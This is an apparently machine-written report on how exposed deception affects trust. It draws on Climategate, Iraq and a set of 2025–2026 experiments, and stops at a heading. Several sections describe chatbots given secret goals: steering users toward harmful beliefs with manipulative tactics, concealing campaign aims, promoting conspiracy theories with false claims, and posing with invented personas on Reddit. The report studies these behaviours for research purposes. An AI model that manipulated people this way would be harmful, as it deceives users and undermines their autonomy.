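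### The leaked climate emails

In November 2009 somebody broke into a server at the University of East Anglia's Climatic Research Unit, in England, and posted more than 1,000 emails and other documents online. In one message Phil Jones, the unit's director, mentioned a "trick" to "hide the decline" in some tree-ring records. Critics named the affair "Climategate" and presented the emails as proof that scientists had doctored their results and suppressed research they disliked. Jones and his colleagues replied that the critics had taken the phrases out of context.

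An independent review cleared Jones. Pennsylvania State University cleared Michael Mann, an American climate scientist involved in the emails, of all four charges against him. The US Environmental Protection Agency found no support for the claim that scientists had manipulated data. Any loss of trust therefore came from an accusation, much as false accusations harmed politicians in Cohen and colleagues' experiment.

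In *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (2012), Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues compared a survey of 2,164 Americans in autumn 2008 with a survey of 1,001 others around the start of 2010, when the leaked climate emails had been in the mainstream news for about a month.

| | Autumn 2008 | Around New Year 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Global warming is happening | 71% | 57% |
| Human activities are the main cause | 57% | 47% |
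| Somewhat or very worried about it | 63% | 50% |
| Trust scientists as a source about it | 83% | 74% |

The emails can explain only part of this. 29 per cent of respondents had heard of them, and about 25 per cent had followed the story at all. Of those who had followed it, 53 per cent said it had lowered their trust in climate scientists, 43 per cent that it had made no difference and 5 per cent that it had raised their trust. About 13 per cent of all Americans therefore reported losing trust because of the emails.

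That figure probably overstates the damage. People who already distrusted climate scientists would naturally say that the emails had lowered their trust, even if their opinion had hardly moved. Still, 69 per cent of those who followed the story agreed that scientists had changed their results to make warming look worse. The survey also came before the inquiries cleared the scientists, so it measured the effect of the accusations at its strongest.

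Other researchers found less damage. *Trust in Scientists*, by Stanford's Political Psychology Research Group, reports a June 2010 survey in which about a third of Americans remembered hearing of the emails, but 71 per cent of those could not recall any details. Only 9 per cent of Americans said the affair showed that climate scientists should not be trusted. Thirteen per cent said that people should not trust the reports of the United Nations climate panel, which had just admitted an error about the melting of Himalayan glaciers. If that error was the reason, an honest mistake did about as much harm as an accusation of fraud, though the two questions are not quite comparable.

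The Stanford researcher Jon Krosnick said at the time that scientists were "overreacting" to the climate email affair, Big Think reported. He thought Americans who had become less sure of global warming were responding to seemingly cooler weather.

### How long the distrust lasted

Distrust over Iraq has lasted longest. In May 2016, 13 years after the invasion, 53 per cent of Britons said they could never forgive Blair, and only 8 per cent thought he had done nothing wrong, according to YouGov's *British public* (2016). These answers reflect the deaths and chaos in Iraq as well as the dossier, so questions about deception are better evidence of how exposed deception affects trust.

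In YouGov's *One in five Britons believe Tony Blair should be tried* (2023), 42 per cent of Britons said that Blair had deliberately misled the public, down from 52 per cent in 2010. Over the same period, the share who did not know rose from 16 to 33 per cent. Among people with an opinion, the share who thought he had deliberately misled the public barely changed, from about 62 to about 63 per cent. The fall seems to be due more to people forgetting the affair, or being too young to remember it, than to people changing their minds.

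In a poll for the tenth anniversary of the Iraq war, reported in Dawn, half of respondents thought Blair had deliberately misled them. Another 31 per cent thought he had genuinely believed Iraq had the weapons, which has always been his defence.

After the climate emails leaked, by contrast, trust in scientists soon stabilised. Leiserowitz and colleagues cite a May 2011 survey in which 76 per cent of Americans trusted scientists about global warming, two points more than just after the leak but below the 83 per cent of 2008. Stanford researchers found no lasting change in the share of people with at least moderate trust in what scientists say about the environment, which was 72 per cent in 2006 and 74 per cent in 2020.

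The difference is not surprising, because most Americans never followed the email story, and those who did could later learn that inquiries had cleared the scientists. Almost everyone in Britain knew about the war, and the weapons were never found. Fauci's mask advice falls somewhere between the two, because people remember that it changed but still argue about whether it was dishonest. Members of Congress were still questioning him about it in 2024, which shows that politicians found the subject useful but is much weaker evidence of what the public thought.

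### Party loyalty and the belief that one was misled

In October 2005, eight in ten Republicans told Gallup that the Bush administration had not deliberately misled the public about Iraqi weapons, compared with 14 per cent of Democrats. Two-thirds of Democrats thought the administration had greatly overstated the threat, as did 14 per cent of Republicans.

In von Sikorski and colleagues' panel, the Austrian candidate's own supporters lowered their opinion of the candidate most after a scandal. Bush's supporters seem to have reacted differently. Most Republicans did not believe there had been a deception to forgive. Supporters start with more trust in a leader than other people do, so they can lose more, but only if they believe the accusation.

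Political views mattered just as much in the climate case. Among Americans who followed the email story, 80 per cent of conservatives said it had lowered their trust in scientists, compared with 9 per cent of liberals. The best single predictor of lost trust was an individualistic outlook, which tends to go with opposition to government action on the climate. The analysis included fewer than 300 people, so the percentages are rough, but the gap is far too large to be chance. Leiserowitz and colleagues compare the emails to a Rorschach test, in which people see their own concerns in an inkblot.

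The mask advice was less partisan at first. The split grew after April 2020, when President Trump announced the new recommendation and said he would not follow it himself. Fauci may have made matters worse in June 2021 by describing criticism of him as "attacks on science", which gave people who disliked him a reason to distrust scientists too. A Republican committee chairman quoted the remark back to him three years later, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fauci unmasked* (2024).

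The partisan gaps make a national average misleading. A nine-point fall in trust could mean that everyone has become slightly more sceptical, or that one group has lost trust entirely while the rest have barely changed their views. A health agency could manage with the first, but the second might leave a large minority unvaccinated, as happened in the parts of Pakistan where Islamist parties were strong.

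### Distrust of later warnings

The 34 per cent of Britons who said in 2003 that they would trust Blair less on other issues were predicting their own behaviour. Later events provide some evidence of whether distrust spread. In 2013 the British government cited intelligence to justify military action in Syria, but Parliament refused to support the action, the first such defeat since the 1780s. Gaskarth writes that members of Parliament were far more sceptical of intelligence than before and that Iraq was a key point of reference.

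By then Blair had left office and another party led the government, so any distrust had spread from the people responsible to government intelligence as an institution. But the vote is at best suggestive evidence of a loss of trust. Members of Parliament could oppose another war in the Middle East without doubting the intelligence, and they had also learned from Iraq how badly an invasion can go.

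A case from 2018 is more direct because it did not involve going to war. The government blamed Russian intelligence officers for trying to kill Sergei Skripal, a former double agent, in the English city of Salisbury. A spokesperson for the Labour Party, which Blair had once led, responded that the history of intelligence on weapons of mass destruction was "problematic to put it mildly". The old deception thus gave critics a ready argument 16 years later, as the CIA's ruse did for the Taliban, although one spokesperson's remark does not show how many voters found it convincing.

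Gaskarth concludes that trust in British intelligence remains low, but he bases this on political debates and gives no poll figures. The polls on Iraq were mostly about Blair and Bush rather than the intelligence agencies, so they cannot show whether the public blamed the agencies, the politicians or both.

Foreign governments became more sceptical as well. In late 2021 Britain and the United States warned that Russia was about to invade Ukraine, and several allies did not believe them until it happened. Chatham House's *The interconnected impacts of the Iraq war* (2023) attributes this partly to the allies' distrust of British and American claims and partly to the allies' own analysts, who expected Russia to stop short of an invasion. American officials complained that the doubts had delayed support for Ukraine. If so, the exaggerated claims about Iraq helped prevent allies from acting on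 an accurate warning in time.

The same episode suggests how credibility might return. The two governments shared much of their intelligence openly, anyone could see the Russian tanks in satellite images, and the invasion proved the warning right. Chatham House thinks this "may well have restored faith" in their analysis. An open forecast that comes true is a better test of honesty than an apology or a promise, which did little to restore trust among deceived players in Schweitzer and colleagues' trust game. However, this test came almost 20 years after the Iraq weapons claims, which is longer than most institutions would want to wait.

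Spillover was more limited in the climate case. Even after the leak, 74 per cent of Americans trusted scientists about global warming, while 56 per cent trusted television weather reporters and 36 per cent trusted the mainstream news media. Health officials may face a different kind of spillover. Sandman argues that many people turned to conspiracy theorists because they had already lost trust, rather than losing trust because they believed conspiracy theories. He offers no data for this either, and the two processes could easily reinforce each other.

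### Why polls cannot isolate the deception

Polls taken before and after a scandal measure the combined effect of everything that happened in between. Between the two climate surveys, American unemployment rose from 6.6 to about 10 per cent, news coverage of the climate fell, and a new president who had promised to deal with climate change took office. The second survey also followed an unusually cold December. Other pollsters had already recorded a decline in belief in global warming in spring 2009, months before the emails leaked.

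Polls taken closer together reduce the problem. Leiserowitz and colleagues mention two polls from late 2009, taken two weeks apart with identical questions, that recorded an 11-point drop in trust in what scientists say about the environment. The economy cannot have changed much in that time. But different organisations ran the polls, and differences in how they chose and interviewed people could account for part of the drop. Polls so close together also cannot show whether the effect lasted.

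Comparing people who followed a story with people who did not would not solve the problem either. Americans who sought out news about the emails probably already had stronger views on the climate. A difference-in-differences study like the one in Pakistan would be hard to do because national polls seldom ask the same people twice and almost everyone hears about a big scandal.

Even perfect polls could not separate the effect of deception on trust from the effect of failure. Blair's government was wrong about the weapons, exaggerated its evidence and took part in a war that went badly, and each of these could have reduced trust in him. Maxey's respondents punished presidents as severely for honest mistakes as for deception, which suggests that being wrong may account for much of the lost support. Separating the two effects would require comparing Britain with an otherwise identical country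 whose government invaded Iraq on the same faulty intelligence but told the public how weak it was. Such a government might not have won the vote for war.

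## Experiments that reveal an AI persuader's hidden aim

Researchers can give a chatbot a secret goal, have it talk to hundreds of people, and choose when each person learns about it. This allows a comparison that real scandals don't, since nobody can rerun a scandal with an honest government. In most of these experiments the goal was harmful, commercial or political, so they are better evidence of the effects of exposure than of whether good intentions soften those effects.

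### A chatbot with a harmful goal

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) recruited 488 Americans to ask a chatbot for advice on a topic they chose, such as whether companies can be trusted with personal data. The chatbot had secret instructions to steer every participant towards a harmful belief. For example, if someone asked about managing money, it might nudge them towards high-risk decisions. It could use 17 manipulative tactics, including flattery and appeals to authority.

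Of the participants, 238 used a chat window with a warning tool called DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, they saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, the tool tagged each manipulative reply, and participants could click a tag to see the suspect phrase, the name of the tactic and the goal it might serve. The other 250 talked to the same chatbot without warnings. Everyone rated their belief in a statement about their topic from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

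People with warnings moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's goal, 78 per cent less than the 15.3 points for people without warnings (*d* = 0.50). They also agreed less that the chatbot had good intentions, averaging 3.51 out of 7 compared with 5.02. The warnings lowered ratings of its ethics by 1.8 points but of its capability by only 1 point.

A commercial version of DISARM would probably work less well. The tested version took its information from the chatbot's own plan, which recorded the tactic behind each reply. When the researchers used software to identify tactics from the text alone, its labels hardly agreed with those of human readers.

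### Learning early and learning late

After the conversation, the researchers told both groups about the manipulation and the hidden goal, then asked them to rate the advice again. The table shows average ratings out of 7.

| | Warned, before debriefing | Warned, after | Not warned, before debriefing | Not warned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice was accurate | 3.76 | 3.15 | 4.91 | 3.93 |
| Advice was helpful | 3.70 | 3.29 | 4.74 | 4.09 |
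| Advice was biased | 5.55 | 5.85 | 4.30 | 5.28 |
| Would act on some of it | 3.23 | 2.81 | 4.24 | 3.63 |

People who learned of the manipulation only at the end lowered their ratings of the advice's accuracy by more than the others did, but they had started higher and still thought better of the advice than people who had known since the third reply. A good first impression may partly last even after people learn it was undeserved. But the people warned earlier had also seen examples of manipulation highlighted in their own conversations, so the difference could be due to stronger evidence rather than the earlier warning.

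In Eisend and colleagues' advertising data, by contrast, disclosure seriously harmed credibility only when it came late. The results may differ because advertisers label their own messages, whereas DISARM exposed something the chatbot was hiding. An early disclosure probably protects a source's reputation only if people credit the source for making it.

Smith and colleagues also measured spillover, by asking about AI assistants in general at the start of the study and again after the debriefing.

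| AI assistants in general (out of 7) | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Give useful, competent advice | 5.22 → 4.84 | 5.26 → 5.04 |
| Have users' best interests in mind | 4.61 → 4.18 | 4.60 → 4.54 |
| Are honest about what they are trying to do | 4.83 → 4.26 | 5.03 → 4.52 |
| Comfortable acting on their advice without checking | 3.47 → 3.07 | 3.29 → 2.99 |

Trust fell on every measure in both groups, although the unwarned group's small drop in benevolence-based trust, the belief that AI assistants have users' best interests in mind, could be chance. This was also the only measure on which the groups' losses reliably differed. In the unwarned group, who learned the chatbot's aim late, integrity-based trust in AI assistants fell by half a point, but benevolence-based trust barely changed even though this chatbot's aim was harmful. They seem to have concluded that AI assistants may hide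 their aims, but not that most aim to harm them.

Some of this distrust is reasonable, because participants had just learned how easily someone can give a chatbot a secret goal. The figures may still overstate the spillover, because participants answered the second set of questions minutes after hearing about one bad example. In Bless and Schwarz's experiment, one bad example was enough to lower ratings of politicians as a class. The study also had no participants who talked to an honest chatbot, so part of the fall in trust could come from the conversation itself.

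A warning that accuses nobody of harmful intent seems to reduce general trust less. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had chatbots argue with 3,208 Americans about housing policy and other political questions. Some participants first read that chatbots can be "prompted" to persuade and may present one side of an issue. The warnings cut the chatbots' influence by 48 per cent. Trust in generative AI was 0.8 points lower among warned participants on a scale from 0 to 100, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A fall of much more than 2 points is unlikely.

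On the same scale, the falls in Smith and colleagues' warned group were roughly 6 to 10 points. The comparison is loose, because Orchinik and Rand compared warned people with unwarned people, while Smith and colleagues compared the same people before and after. But it suggests that people can learn to be wary of a persuasive chatbot without losing much trust in the technology, at least until they discover that a chatbot has tried to harm them.

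### Disclosing a campaign's aim

Most chatbots in DISARM-style experiments don't represent anyone in particular. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested one that represented a political campaign. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults each talked to it about one of 60 policies. The researchers introduced the chat as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. The chatbot argued using facts and evidence, and was instructed not to reveal that it was trying to persuade.

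One group saw no disclosure. A second saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated. A third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 with no disclosure, 13.1 points with the label alone and 6.3 points with both the label and the instructions.

People who had read the instructions found the conversation more manipulative than those who had seen only the label (by 0.62 points out of 7) and argued against it more in their heads (0.49 points). They were not reliably angrier, and anger was low in all three groups. This looks more like persuasion knowledge than reactance, which involves both anger and counter-arguing.

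Participants who knew the chatbot's instructions also considered the campaign's methods less acceptable (by 0.34 points out of 7) and favoured stronger penalties against the campaign (by 0.35 points). The AI label alone had no such effect. The effects were modest, but the chatbot had relied on facts and evidence, so even a campaign that avoids crude falsehoods can be judged more harshly for hiding its purpose.

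Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also checked whether people who already supported the policy reacted more mildly. Opponents were angrier and argued back more overall, but the disclosure had a similar effect on both groups, so sympathy for the cause did not noticeably reduce the reaction to the concealment. This test covered only anger and counter-arguing, not judgements of the campaign.

Participants read the instructions before the chat, so they never experienced being fooled. The researchers also did not ask whether participants would believe the campaign's next claim. A campaign whose instructions leaked after the chat could lose more trust than this, but it would already have gained the full 13 points of support.

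### Why naming the author does less

The AI label in the British experiment may have failed to affect participants because it gave them no new information. Between 98 and 99 per cent of participants in every group knew they had been talking to a chatbot, and almost 30 per cent of those who saw no label remembered seeing one.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because labels also fail when people are unsure who wrote a message. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They labelled it as the work of an expert AI model or a human policy expert, or left it unlabelled. Without a label, 39 per cent of readers thought a person had written it and 31 per cent thought an AI had. The arguments raised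 support for the policies by 9.7 points on average. The labels had no reliable effect on this increase, on how accurate readers thought the message was, or on whether they would share it. Among older readers, however, the message was about 3 points less persuasive with the AI label than with the human one.

Revealed intent probably matters more because it gives people a reason to suspect that evidence was left out. Suppose a message lists four studies that found benefits from a policy. A reader who learns that a computer compiled the list can still take the four studies at face value. If she learns that someone told the computer to argue for the policy, she may wonder how many studies found no benefit. In Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, the messages openly argued for a policy under all three labels, so readers could discount them as one-sided whichever label they saw.

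People may still think less of someone who uses AI. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises 13 experiments, with more than 3,000 participants, in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust because it made the work seem less legitimate. This is compatible with the results on persuasion, because a reader can accept an AI-written argument and still think the sender should have written it themselves.

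Even telling people about an AI's aim does not always reduce its influence. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 keen readers chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a fifth of the books were secretly marked for promotion. When a chatbot pushed the promoted books, 61 per cent of participants chose one, against 22 per cent with an ordinary search page. Warning people about the promotion and labelling the books "Sponsored" reduced the figure only to 56 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. A sponsored book can still be a good read, so shoppers had less reason to resist than people asking for advice about their lives.

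Learning about a persuader's methods may also change what people say about it more than what they believe. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets each had four conversations with a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In some conversations, the headset secretly sent the chatbot their heart rate and pupil size so it could adapt its arguments. While this was secret, participants rated the chatbot as more persuasive when it had the data (3.75 out of 7, compared with 2.33 without).

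Halfway through, the researchers told participants about the sensing. Ratings of persuasiveness dropped by about 1.6 points, but participants' opinions moved towards the chatbot's position about as much as before. The disclosure always came at the same point in the session, so tiredness or boredom could have contributed to the drop. With 24 participants, the researchers could also have missed a real change in how far opinions moved.

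### Beliefs and choices after the truth comes out

Smith and colleagues did not ask participants about their topic again after the debriefing, so it is unclear how much of the 15-point shift in the unwarned group remained. Two other experiments did measure what people did or believed after learning the AI's hidden aim.

Salvi and colleagues let participants swap their chosen book for a dollar, then told them which books the researchers had promoted and offered the swap again. At first, between 30 and 39 per cent kept their book. That share fell by about 5 percentage points among people whose chatbot had pushed the promoted books, and by about 1 point among those who had used an ordinary search. Most people stuck with their decision, as did most of Loewenstein and colleagues' participants after learning of the pre-ticked answers. The figures include people who had not picked a promoted book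 and had little reason to change their minds.

False beliefs were easier to undo. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. In their first experiment, with 1,092 participants, a chatbot argued for the theory with some people and against it with others. Belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it.

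The researchers then revealed the deception to the participants who had heard the case for the theory, and a second chatbot rebutted the first one's false claims one by one. Belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to almost 6 points below its starting level. In Cohen and colleagues' study, fictional politicians remained under suspicion after a refutation, so exposing the deception and answering each claim may work better than a rebuttal alone. Some participants may also have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

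Before the correction, the misleading conversation had raised trust in generative AI slightly more than the accurate one had (0.52 versus 0.37 points out of 7). Costello and colleagues did not report whether trust fell once people learned they had been misled.

### Hidden aims that were meant to help

Few of these chatbots were trying to help the people they misled.

| Study | What the persuader was trying to do | Type of aim |
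|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | Steer people towards a harmful belief | Harmful |
| Salvi and colleagues | Get people to choose promoted books | Commercial |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Win support for a policy | Political |
| Orchinik and Rand | Change a political opinion | Political |
| Wei and colleagues | Argue against an everyday opinion | Neither harmful nor benign |
| Costello and colleagues | Promote or debunk a conspiracy theory | Harmful or benign |

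Smith and colleagues adapted their chatbot from the experiment that came closest to testing whether a kind motive helps. In that experiment, reported in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in Britain and the United States ask a chatbot for everyday advice. For some, the chatbot had a harmful secret goal, such as making a lonely user dependent on it. For others, it used the same manipulative tactics for a prosocial secret goal, such as encouraging healthy ways of coping. The researchers revealed the goal at the end.

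Shen and colleagues asked participants whether they trusted the chatbot's intentions before revealing its hidden goal, but not afterwards. After the reveal, they asked how morally wrong the goal was, which doesn't measure whether people would trust the chatbot again. This design could have shown whether people forgive a chatbot that manipulates them for their own good if the question about trust had been repeated after the reveal.

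Costello and colleagues' debunking chatbot also had a benign aim but sometimes used dishonest means. An automated fact-check rated about 12 per cent of its claims in the first experiment as false, so it occasionally used falsehoods to lead people towards the truth. The researchers measured belief after a correction only among people it had led away from the truth.

*Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?* (2025) provides a small piece of direct evidence. It examines the external displays that automated vehicles use to communicate with other road users. A misleading signal on such a display could sometimes make an encounter safer or quicker for everyone. Participants who knew in advance that the display might deceive them trusted it less than participants who did not know, whether or not it deceived them.

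If that result holds more widely, a known policy of benevolent deception reduces trust even when the source is honest, because people can't tell when that is. However, these participants had learned only that deception was possible, whereas someone who discovers a specific well-meant lie can also see whether it helped.

### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

In April 2025 the moderators of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, revealed that University of Zurich researchers had been testing AI persuasion on its members without their knowledge. Members post an opinion and invite others to change it, then award a "delta" to any comment that succeeds. According to The Decoder, AI accounts posted 1,783 comments over four months without users noticing. The most successful version, which tailored its arguments to each person, had a success rate of 18 per cent.

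Many of the accounts had invented life stories. A moderator quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) said the bots had claimed to be a black man and a sexual assault survivor. The software developer Simon Willison reproduces part of the planned instructions, which banned lying about facts and real events but allowed the AI to make up a persona and past experiences.

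The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but argued that "the high societal importance of this topic" justified the study, according to the partisan site MRC Free Speech America (2025). They also said that one of them had checked every comment for harmful content. The moderators replied that the researchers had not needed to experiment on people without their consent. Search Engine Journal reported that the moderators also accused the researchers of switching to personalised arguments that the university's ethics commission had not authorised.

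Many users were furious. Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced legal action, Live Science reported. The university issued a formal warning but at first defended the project, telling the moderators that its insights were important and its risks minimal. Its ethics committee had earlier called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised telling participants as much as possible, according to iAfrica. After the outcry, the university said the researchers would not publish their results and that it would review such studies more strictly, in consultation with online communities.

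Forum members had asked people to try to change their minds, so the researchers hid the author and the experiment but not the intent to persuade. The members' anger still seems compatible with the finding that AI labels make little difference, because the labelled messages in Gallegos and colleagues' study relied on evidence and expert opinion, which a reader can assess whoever wrote them. A survivor's account of an assault is persuasive because the person telling it lived through it, so a reader who learns that a computer invented it can no longer treat it as evidence. Members had also not agreed to take part in research, and many might have objected even if every comment had been true.

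The public purpose did little to placate the people who complained. This fits Lupoli and colleagues' finding that people resent a well-meant deception when someone else has decided what is good for them, although here the deception was expected to benefit mainly society rather than the people deceived. Angry comments are a poor measure of the average member's reaction, because people who did not mind had less reason to write.

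Nobody seems to have published a measurement of trust on the forum afterwards. Researchers could still look for signs of lost trust in its public records, for example by checking whether members awarded fewer deltas or accused each other of being bots more often than on similar forums. Participants in *PeerPen* (2026), a study of an AI writing tool for online mental health support, expected that people who knew some replies might come from an AI would begin to doubt the ones written by humans.

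## What the evidence predicts for an AI safety campaign exposed as manipulative

An AI safety campaign in the United States in late 2026 addresses a public already worried about AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned about AI as a threat to human survival and 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, and that about eight in ten considered it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a September poll, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it.

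These figures measure opinions of AI, not trust in the companies, researchers and campaigners who talk about it. Many people want independent standards, which suggests they would rather not rely on AI companies' own word, but someone who trusts a company may still want an outside check. Politicians can add little to a campaign's credibility. Ortutay and Sanders report that few Americans think either major party is better at handling AI.

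It is also unclear how many people already suspect campaigners of exaggerating. The 27 per cent who did not tell Quinnipiac they were concerned are a poor guide, because some worried people may also think campaigners overstate the danger, and people who aren't worried may think campaigners are sincere but wrong. Existing suspicion matters because a campaign that people consider honest has more trust to lose. In Martin and colleagues' experiment, an attack on politicians' honesty hardly changed trust, probably because readers already had a low opinion of politicians.

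### The dispute over Jacob Coxon's resignation

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic. He wrote on X that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", and that their own staff sincerely think the technology might wipe out humanity before the decade ends. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the post passed 150 million views. Posts about earlier resignations over safety drew far fewer views. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives 6.1 million for Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024, and about one million for Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026.

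Several colleagues supported Coxon publicly. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Another Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop".

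Coxon seems to have expected people to suspect a publicity stunt, because he denied it in his posts. In an interview (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*), he said he had given up his equity to leave. He left two months before it would have vested, so he no longer stood to gain from making Anthropic's technology sound powerful.

Others suspected a campaign anyway. An editorial on the website Issues & Insights, excerpted by Welborn (2026) in *Who’s Orchestrating The AI-Hysteria Campaign?*, argued that such a sudden panic "can't be organic". Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, described an orchestrated media strategy by an ideological group that Coxon had belonged to before he joined the AI companies. Goertzel has spent decades trying to build human-level AI, which gives him reasons to resist calls to stop, but he still thought Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt".

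On 24 September, Pirate Wires' *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said DEY., a public relations firm with many prominent AI safety clients, was booking Coxon's interviews. One source said the firm had also arranged in advance for Nate Soares, a well-known AI safety advocate, to give interviews that coincided with Coxon's announcement. Coxon had said he was not working with any third party.

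Both accounts could be true. Coxon might have honestly denied having help and accepted it later, and the firm could have booked Soares without telling Coxon. If the allegation is right and Coxon knew, he misled people about who was helping him, which is a reason to treat what he says about himself with more caution.

A publicist's involvement would not show that Coxon's warning was insincere. Companies, charities and universities all hire publicists to take claims they believe to journalists. Coxon's central claim was about what people inside the AI companies think, and several of them confirmed it under their own names. A publicist could not easily have made Hubinger say that his own employer has no plan.

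Polls reveal little about the allegation's effect. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) comes closest to a before-and-after comparison. In its survey of 1 to 5 October, 46 per cent of Americans viewed AI favourably and 45 per cent unfavourably, compared with 42 and 51 per cent a month earlier. The allegation might have caused this change by discrediting the warnings, but so might other AI news in those weeks, and shifts of four to six points between two ordinary polls can be partly chance. The question was also about AI, not about Coxon or the people who agree with him.

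Worry about AI did not collapse. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, had reported a Politico poll on 18 September in which most Americans accepted that AI could destroy humanity. Quinnipiac published its 73 per cent figure six days after the allegation. The polls asked different questions, so a small fall in worry could have gone unnoticed. Many respondents had probably never heard of the publicist.

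### Paid persuasion about AI policy

Both sides of the argument over AI policy pay to reach the public, and some do it openly. In April 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer described an event in Berkeley, California, hosted by the Frame Fellowship programme. People who normally made videos about romance novels, climate change or tech tips got advice on spreading the message that rogue AI could wipe out humankind. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* also reported from inside an AI safety "influencer bootcamp". Organisers who let journalists in are open about their programme, but someone who later sees one of the videos may not know about it.

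Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* reported that the nonprofit arm of an AI industry super PAC, a fund that can spend unlimited sums on elections, had begun running advertisements. The advertisements urged lawmakers to protect children, jobs and intellectual property by setting AI standards that would let American companies win. An industry group can thus use the language of protection while lobbying for rules that suit it.

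Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November 2026, concluded that more than 80 influencers on X had probably been paid to share articles about AI, usually without telling their followers. It traced their shortened links through a tracking address that appears to belong to Urban Legend, an influencer marketing firm, which declined to comment. Most of the two dozen or more campaigns favoured the AI industry, for example by defending chip sales to China or attacking "AI doomers". Only three of the promoted articles were cautionary or pro-safety. One influencer did disclose an advertisement for Build American AI, a group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

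This evidence is stronger than that from the unnamed sources in the Coxon case because other people can follow the same links. It shows which firm probably handled the payments but usually not which client paid.

The people who make these accusations have interests too:

| Who made the accusation | Target | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Pirate Wires | Coxon and his alleged publicist | Its founder, Mike Solana, has also worked for Founders Fund, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies |
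| Model Republic | Mainly pro-industry influencers | It has ties to The Midas Project, which campaigns to hold AI companies to account |
| The Dossier | Humans First, a group critical of AI companies | It is the newsletter of Jordan Schachtel, who advises a pro-industry political group |

The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* alleges that Humans First poses as a bipartisan grassroots movement but was really created by effective altruists, whose movement has funded much AI safety work. According to Model Republic, Schachtel is a senior policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, a group linked to President Trump's AI adviser David Sacks, and some of the Urban Legend campaigns promoted his articles.

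These interests would affect how the public heard about a real deception by an AI safety campaign, though they don't make an accusation false. People who want the campaign to fail would probably be the first to look for deception, and they would choose the wording that most people first heard.

### Trust in the exposed group

Suppose a campaign group stages a video of an accident in which an AI system injures someone, and presents it as real. The video helps pass a law requiring safety tests for powerful AI models. A journalist then proves that the accident never happened, and the group replies that it was trying to save lives.

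The group would probably lose most in integrity-based trust, so fewer people would believe its next claim. The best evidence is Wang and Huang's finding that people who had seen a government denial exposed were still less likely to believe a new one three weeks later. Barnes and colleagues' students also gave less credence to a scientist's new claim after learning of earlier fraud. It seems reasonable to guess that trust would fall by between a third and three-fifths of a standard deviation among people who hear about the staged accident and accept that it was staged. Overconfidence reduced trust in the government representative by roughly the lower figure in Batteux and colleagues' experiment, and fraud reduced trust in the scientist by the upper one.

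The average loss of trust across the country would be smaller, because many people would never hear about the staged accident. Only 29 per cent of Americans had heard of the leaked climate emails about a month into mainstream coverage. If the same share heard about the accident and their trust fell by half a standard deviation, the national average would fall by about 0.15 standard deviations. The people who had heard would include many of the journalists, officials and donors a campaign depends on, so a national poll could understate the damage.

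These findings apply moderately well to a campaign group. Like the scientist in Barnes and colleagues' experiment, it asks people to believe things they cannot check. But people can ignore a campaign group they distrust, while they still have to deal with a government they distrust, so the group may get fewer chances than a ministry to show that it has become honest.

Good intentions would probably preserve some benevolence-based trust, mostly among people who already shared the group's fears. But a catastrophe prevented by a safety law would be invisible, unlike the dollar that a kind lie won for Levine and Schweitzer's players. The group would be unwise to count on its explanation, since explanations barely improved the ratings of exposed liars in Lupoli's research.

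### Distrust of allied groups

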